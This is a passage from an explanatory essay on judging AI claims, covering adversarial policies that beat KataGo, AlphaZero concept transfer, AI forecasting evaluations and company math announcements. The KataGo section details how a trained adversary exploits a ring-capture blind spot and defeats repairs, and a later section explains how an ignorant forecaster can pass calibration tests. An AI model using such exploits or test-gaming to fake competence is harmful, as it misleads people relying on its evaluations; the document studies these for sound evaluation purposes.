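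Even a long record of wins, which seems much safer evidence than one game, can miss a serious weakness. KataGo had an excellent record, and Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using it since 2019 as an opponent and to analyse their own games. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. Amateurs beat this adversary, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour even on a fast home computer.

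KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could query while planning its moves to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and worked up to the strongest. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without lookahead, by tricking it into passing too early and so ending the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule, after which that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it exploited a much deeper flaw.

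In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, and then surrounded the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Human players find such positions easy to handle. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method that fails when the group is large. He also pointed out that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from.

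Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out its attack himself. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

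Others have repeated the attack against the strong Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. As in Goldman's problem of the disciples, an outsider who consulted all of these programs about a ring position might get the same wrong answer from each, because they had learned the game in much the same way.

The result also breaks an assumption behind Elo ratings, that a player's chances depend only on the difference between the two players' ratings. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any human who plays Go reasonably well beats the adversary. A score of 97.3% corresponds to a gap of about 620 points, so a rating based on those 1,000 games alone would put the adversary far above KataGo and therefore, wrongly, far above every human.

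### Attempts at repair

Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won hardly any games against the new networks. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against these networks, and it was soon winning 47% of games against one from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for longer. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, hoping to use up the possible attacks. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

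| Repaired program | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | A newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
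| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks take more computing power, and one attack almost stopped working when the program looked further ahead. But each repair mainly protected against attacks already used against the program. The variations among attacks look minor to a human, who can defend against all of them in about the same way. The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the cause is the training method, or deep learning in general, rather than one type of network.

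Two stronger KataGo networks appeared on the project's site in the spring of 2026, so the attack figures for the 2024 networks may not hold for them. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

Some people concluded that KataGo had never been superhuman. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues this on the grounds that strong humans can carry out the attack. Others replied that the humans had needed a computer and a great deal of computation to find it, much as a chess player might use a computer to prepare a surprise for a particular opponent. Both sides agree that KataGo beats any human who plays ordinary Go on even terms, and that it has lost to humans who knew about the attack.

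A win record therefore measures a program's strength against the opponents it has met, under the conditions of those games. It helps predict results against similar opponents, but it is much weaker evidence about an opponent who has studied the program for weaknesses, unless some of the earlier opponents had done that too. More games of the usual kind would not have helped, since years of them had not exposed the ring weakness. To judge how far to trust a record, an outsider can ask who the opponents were and whether anyone had a good reason, and enough computing power, to look for a way to beat the program.

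### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, said even three stones would have been difficult if humans had not spent the past ten years learning from AI. If he is right, people can learn something from the programs' strange moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this directly in chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing itself, without learning from human games.

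When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network turns the position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, and that the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. That gap gives the stronger version an expected score of 0.61. Something AlphaZero learned late in its training probably makes a difference in these positions.

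For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that satisfied

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z stands for the network's numbers at that step. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the others. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Many sets of weights can do this, so the method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

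Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

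The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues identified the patterns of numbers that occur in AlphaZero's games and those that occur in games between human grandmasters, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. Passing the second filter doesn't prove that no human has had the idea. Schut and colleagues say that parts of one concept they describe were already known, but the way AlphaZero combined them seemed new.

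In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour helped White because the pawn move weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

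Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
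|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but four is a very small sample, and nearly half of the total gain came from the first. After study, the grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the puzzles were independent, luck alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

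A bigger worry is that the grandmasters may not have picked up the particular concepts, but simply realised that these puzzles tend to have strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players this good look for unusual ideas anyway. The experiment with the program's student controlled for this by having some students study random positions, but the experiment with humans had no control. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally odd puzzles based on *other* concepts would have helped to separate the two explanations.

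Even so, this tests an unfamiliar framework better than asking people who have learned it whether they find it convincing. The mathematicians who mastered Mochizuki's theory could discuss it fluently and still disagree about whether its central step works. The grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen, and someone who understood none of it could count their correct answers. Improvement is evidence that the framework contains something real. A failure to improve would have been weaker evidence against it, because a few puzzles may be too few to teach a difficult idea, and the first filter had already removed any concept that AlphaZero's student could not learn.

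The count depends on which moves are treated as correct. Schut and colleagues marked a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so they measured how well people learned to agree with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are usually good answers, but KataGo was also very strong, and anyone who had learned to copy its judgement of rings would have become a worse player. The grandmasters could instead play out such positions against opponents of their own strength, before and after studying the concepts. If they won more often afterwards, the evidence would not depend on AlphaZero having been right.

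## AI forecasters: judging by predictions that come true or fail

Forecasts become exoteric, in Goldman's sense, when the date they refer to arrives, because anyone can then see whether, for example, an election went the way the forecaster expected. But a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 70%, so an outsider has to judge many forecasts together, and a poor scoring method can make a weak forecaster look strong.

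In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting system named FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of instructions for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model searched for news, weighed reasons for and against an event, and gave a probability. Phan and colleagues tested the system on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts of public events and combines them into a crowd forecast. The system's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%. Crowds usually forecast better than the individuals in them, so Phan and colleagues reasoned that a system that matched the crowd was superhuman.

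The announcement didn't define "accuracy". On the forum LessWrong, where the announcement appeared as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reader guessed that it meant the average probability given to whatever happened. That measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.58 by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 by claiming to be certain. If "accuracy" instead meant the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, a forecast of 51% would count as much as one of 99%.

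### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasters therefore prefer scores that nobody can expect to improve by misreporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write f for the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of

(f − o)²

over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Honesty pays because a person who believes the chance is p and says f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

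A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen, so that 80% of the events it puts at 80% occur. Calibration is easy to mistake for skill. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and two people forecast the rain each morning. One gives a 50% chance every day, while the other gives 100% on the five wet days and 0% on the five dry ones. Both are calibrated, but only the second can tell which days will be wet.

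| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% on all ten days | Rain on 5 of the 10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 80% on five days, 20% on the other five | Rain on 4 of the first five and 1 of the others | 0.16 |

The second forecaster favored the correct outcome on eight days, which add 0.2² = 0.04 each, and the wrong outcome on two, which add 0.8² = 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 a day. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

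If one groups the forecasts by their stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is 0 for both forecasters. Resolution is the average squared distance between how often it rained in each group and how often it rained overall. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.3² = 0.09 for the second. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second forecaster's score is therefore 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

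Because of that last term, Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. Someone who gives a 5% chance to a fair twenty-sided die landing on a particular face will average about 0.05, while someone equally knowledgeable who gives a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads will score 0.25.

### Re-testing the "superhuman" forecaster

Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 new questions that all opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195, and the Metaculus crowd did better, with 0.141. The system's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of someone who always says 50%.

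One likely reason for the difference is that answers had leaked into the original test. Phan and colleagues asked about events that were already over and tried to keep later information from the model. They assumed its training data ended in October 2023, but Halawi found that it could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, the answer to one of the Metaculus questions. They also limited the news search by date. A reader tried this with one of the announcement's examples, an Israeli attack on Iran, by setting Google to show only pages from before October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Another reader pointed out that even unedited articles can leak answers, because search engines may give a higher rank to articles that turned out to be right.

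The developers replied that they had screened the articles more carefully than their critics assumed, and Halawi's result came from a single re-test that he posted on social media. But leaks are hard to rule out in any test on past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe many kinds of leak in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and urge caution about claims that language models match human forecasters. Leaks are damaging because they help a poor forecaster pass as easily as a good one, which pushes the test's likelihood ratio towards 1.

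The choice of questions and the scoring may have helped the system too. The announcement didn't explain how the developers had picked the 177 questions, and on easy ones even a weak forecaster can come close to the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the system beat the crowd only after the developers had processed its forecasts further, and suggests a fairer comparison, in which the crowd's forecasts get the same treatment. (FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, and says that a simple system with superhuman skill would make much of its work obsolete.)

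FutureSearch also criticises the human baselines in other papers from 2024. One paper compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions, and counted the two as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, and a person who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so that person would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd. Another paper used prices from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, on questions that would close within two weeks. Many of those markets probably had few traders, so beating them would be weak evidence of being able to beat good forecasters.

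### Where AI forecasters stand now

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. As the research group Epoch AI points out, a model can't have learned the answers in training if nobody knows them. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects like share prices and armed conflicts.

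The test's two human baselines are the general public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

AI overtook the public first. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median public forecast ranked second on ForecastBench in autumn 2024, behind only the superforecasters, and had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The superforecasters still led then, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

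In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. The p-value for its comparison with them was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time.

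The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute gives the same caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until that round takes place, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each question was.

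On the market questions, forecasters also see the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score for copying that price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price scores about 71. The institute's baseline models score 68 with the price and only 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to demonstrably beating it were Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, who had also seen the price. A middling score on these questions therefore shows mostly that a system can use the price it is given, but copying the price doesn't account for Cassi's result.

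Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which its ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus also picks the ten bots by their results on *other* questions, since the best ten out of 173 on the shared questions would owe some of their success to luck. When an event happens, the bots' score is

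100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

so a negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
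| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. The cup also has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the humans and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again,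 according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Another AI system from the spring top ten had dropped to 40th.

Together, the results show that AI now forecasts better than the public, and about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. They don't show whether AI or the best humans are slightly better.

### How many questions it takes

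The figures in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* give a rough idea of how hard that would be to find out. The teams shared 99 questions. The width of the interval implies that the difference between them varied from question to question with a standard deviation, s, of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

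n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

questions. For a gap of 1.25 points, n is about 1,600. At 100 shared questions a tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years, and developers would have replaced the bots many times by then. In the spring of 2025, when the gap was 20 points and s was about 42, some 35 questions would have been enough.

An outsider should therefore be wary of a claim that a system is "statistically indistinguishable" from experts, because a short test will often give that result even for a clearly worse system. The width of the interval is more informative. In early 2025 the results were consistent with the bots being 28 points behind, but by the spring of 2026 a gap of more than about 5 points was implausible.

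Testing a system on more questions of the same kind wouldn't show how it does on other kinds, just as more ordinary games wouldn't have exposed KataGo's trouble with rings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AI progress is another weak spot, and Astral Codex Ten says that forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. That miss alone proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% forecast should happen.

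### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated only if it rains on half of the days. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1998) proves that someone who knows nothing about the weather can choose forecasts partly at random and, over enough days, come as close to perfect calibration as they like, whatever the weather does.

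A simplified method that Foster published in 1999 needs only a record of past forecasts. A forecaster might use 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tally for each value how many more days it rained than those forecasts implied. The tally can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. If some value has a tally of exactly zero, the forecaster can safely use it. Otherwise, the tally must switch from positive to negative between two neighbouring values.

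Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than forecasts of 40% implied, and on 3 fewer days than forecasts of 50% implied. The forecaster now chooses between the two at random, saying 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 40% increases the excess, while a forecast of 50% reduces the shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected worsening and the expected improvement nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and the remainder shrinks as the forecaster uses steps smaller than 10 percentage points.

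The forecaster has to draw lots because, if it followed a fixed rule, the weather could be rainy whenever the forecast was below 50% and dry whenever it wasn't, and the forecaster would never become calibrated. The proof assumes that the weather doesn't depend on that day's draw.

Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) proved that a large class of tests shares calibration's weakness. These tests give a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass each one at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test with a 95% chance, on any sequence of weather.

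Sandroni treats the test as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to reveal the odds of each possible sequence in advance, the forecaster could report those odds and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, knowing the other side's plan first gives no advantage in such a game, as long as both sides can randomise. So there must be a way to choose forecasts at random that passes just as often without knowing the odds.

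Sandroni's theorem shows that this strategy exists, but not that anyone can compute it. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass without solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The theorem also applies only to tests that a true expert would pass whatever the true probabilities are. A rule such as "the Brier score must be below 0.20" doesn't qualify, because someone who correctly gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin will fail it in the long run. To use the rule sensibly, an outsider has to know how predictable the events are, and experts disagree about that too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that trained humans are already close to the limit for geopolitical events, while Alexander isn't sure.

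### Comparing two forecasters

An outsider comparing two forecasters on the same questions no longer needs to know how predictable the events are. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein consider one such comparison in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008). Their test multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes and favours the forecaster with the larger product. In the rain example, the second forecaster's product is about 6.9 times the first's.

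Suppose A knows the true probabilities and B doesn't. Divide B's product by A's. On a day when the true chance of rain is 80% and B says 50%, rain multiplies this ratio by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1

It comes to 1 whatever B forecasts, so the expected value of the ratio never rises above where it started. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty, so B has at most a 5% chance of finishing 20 times ahead of A. Choosing forecasts at random doesn't improve that chance. The ratio usually falls when the two disagree, and after 20 days like this one it would typically be about 1/50. B can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same forecasts as A.

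Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart propose another method in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008). A tester sorts the days by what both forecasters said and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. On the days when the first forecaster said 50% and the second said 80%, it rained four times out of five. The second forecaster is therefore calibrated in this group, while the first is not, despite being calibrated overall. Someone who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in every group, given enough days. An ignorant forecaster can't achieve this by choosing forecasts at random, because the groups also depend on what the other forecaster says.

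Both methods require the forecasters to answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. Metaculus meets this condition, and its head-to-head score is the logarithm of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's ratio, multiplied by 100. ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters doesn't, because the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which Hatch wrote for Good Judgment, quotes the Forecasting Research Institute confirming this. Even a perfect comparison shows only which of two forecasters is better, and both may be poor. Herrmann's method of weighting experts by past success has the same limit.

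The reasoning about ratios also applies to betting profits. At fair prices, nobody has more than a 1 in N chance of multiplying a stake by N. One of the developers of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a 55,000-fold gain. A single person would have had at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that by luck. But if a million people had tried, up to 18 might have succeeded by luck, so an outsider needs to know roughly how many tried. Profits can also come from speed. An AI system can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, which a superforecaster with equally good judgement couldn't do.

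### Checks before the outcome is known

Many important forecasts won't resolve for years. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. That agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, and the two AI systems may have relied on similar models and the same web pages.

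In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr propose a partial remedy, which is to check whether a model's answers contradict each other. It may be obvious that two answers can't both be right even if nobody can tell which one is. They found that a chess program far stronger than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. These checks needed only the rules of chess, whereas finding KataGo's blind spot had required an adversary that was expensive to train. In forecasting, they found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse and then better again, although a record can only improve.

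Users of FiveThirtyNine found similar mistakes within days. It gave a 35% chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance that it would before 2040, even though the second period includes the first. It also gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, which is impossible because all of California's teams play in the same conference and each conference sends only one team.

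A later paper by Paleka, Tramèr and others, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, and so will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a given party wins. A trader who sells the forecaster one ticket on each party collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

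Failing such a check proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't prove that humans would do better. Phan and colleagues admitted that their system's probabilities weren't always consistent, and pointed out that those in prediction markets aren't either. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a developer could add a step that adjusts the probabilities until they fit together, without the system knowing anything more about the world. For the question about colds, an outsider could also ask for the chance that the rate halves by 2035, which can't be higher than the chance for 2040. Answers of 3% for 2035 and 7% for 2040 would pass, and so would 30% and 70%.

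## Company announcements: the Erdős problems, Yang–Mills and cryptography

Unlike a forecast, a company's announcement of a discovery usually has no date known in advance when it can be checked. When the announcement is made, an outsider can judge it by little more than the company's wording, its motives, and what people who have seen more say about it.

The companies' motives are easy to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned difficult mathematics into marketing in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI says it put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. A company in such a race has reason both to announce a real discovery and to exaggerate a modest one, so an announcement alone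 is weak evidence.

### What "open" meant

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many conjectures, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and labels each one open or solved. Weil said the ten had been "open for decades", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

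Bloom immediately called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reports. On his site, "open" means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers with solutions he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the OpenAI researchers soon deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

Each part of Weil's claim was defensible on its own. GPT-5 had found solutions, in the sense that it located them in the literature, and Bloom's site did list the problems as "open". Together, the two parts credited GPT-5 with proving new theorems, when it had shown that it could search a scattered literature. Literature search is useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao sees such tasks as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

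Bloom could refute Weil's claim quickly because it concerned problems on his own public list, and he knew what its labels meant. By contrast, OpenAI said in September 2026 that an internal model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems" but did not name them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nobody could check that claim, as Bloom had checked Weil's, until the company published the papers in October.

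OpenAI's next famous Erdős result held up. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved this. The conjecture was 80 years old and well known, so it was unlikely to have been called open only because one person had missed a paper that solved it.

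Shein (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, reports OpenAI's statement that outside mathematicians had reviewed the result. That alone is modest evidence, because the company itself reported their verdict. But OpenAI also published the disproof, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes in it. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the work has already led to further results, and people trying to build on it would probably have found any error. Futurism quotes the announcement as also saying that the AI had "autonomously solved" the problem. A correct proof is no evidence that the AI worked autonomously, because it would be just as correct if a person had supplied the main idea.

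### First Proof: sealing the answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried to test such claims without relying on a company's account. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own research. They had proved an answer to each in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system, and released the key on February 13. They took no funding for the project and no work from AI companies.

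They had first tried about twenty questions on the best public models. If a model found an earlier answer they hadn't known about, they dropped the question, which guarded against repeating the mistake over the Erdős problems. But the trials exposed the questions, though not the answers, to Google's and OpenAI's servers for a few days or weeks.

Because the answers were sealed, a model couldn't find or remember them. Companies couldn't choose questions to suit their models, and the authors couldn't quietly change an answer after seeing the models' solutions. Nobody who posted a solution before the deadline could have copied it.

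The results were hard to score. AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* put the number at up to eight, counting partial solutions. There was no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much a human had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation would require.

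Picking the best of several attempts can greatly raise a model's apparent success rate. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. An expert who recognises the successful attempt has then supplied much of the apparent ability.

The organisers closed most of these gaps in the next round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe.

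| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Companies and the public | The organisers |
| Human help | Nobody could verify how much | Almost certainly none |
| Who judged the solutions | Mathematicians in an online discussion | 30 referees, who didn't know which system wrote what |
| Questions solved by at least one system | 6 to 8 of 10, depending on who counted | 7 of 10 |

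In June a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had errors so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction. The best of the four systems got six or seven of the ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. That score probably understates what the systems could do on an average question with a short proof, because the organisers had tested the candidate questions on several strong models, which had failed on all ten that made the final list.

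The contributors also wrote down beforehand how new and how difficult they thought their solutions were. Richard Schwartz posed a variant of a question about Möbius bands that he had answered in an earlier paper. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, and several of their solutions contained his phrasing without citing him. On another problem, which had taken three specialists four to five weeks, one system found a correct proof that differed from theirs and impressed the referees. Without those statements, an outsider might have given the systems equal credit for both problems.

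The referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the cited result. Such a proof looks unusually thorough to someone who can't tell which steps are hard.

Ten questions are still very few. A company can offer far more, but outsiders then need to know how many it tried. For its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results, or about nine groups for every hundred problems. The number of solved problems that the company thought too minor to publish is unknown. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, so companies do not make the selection.

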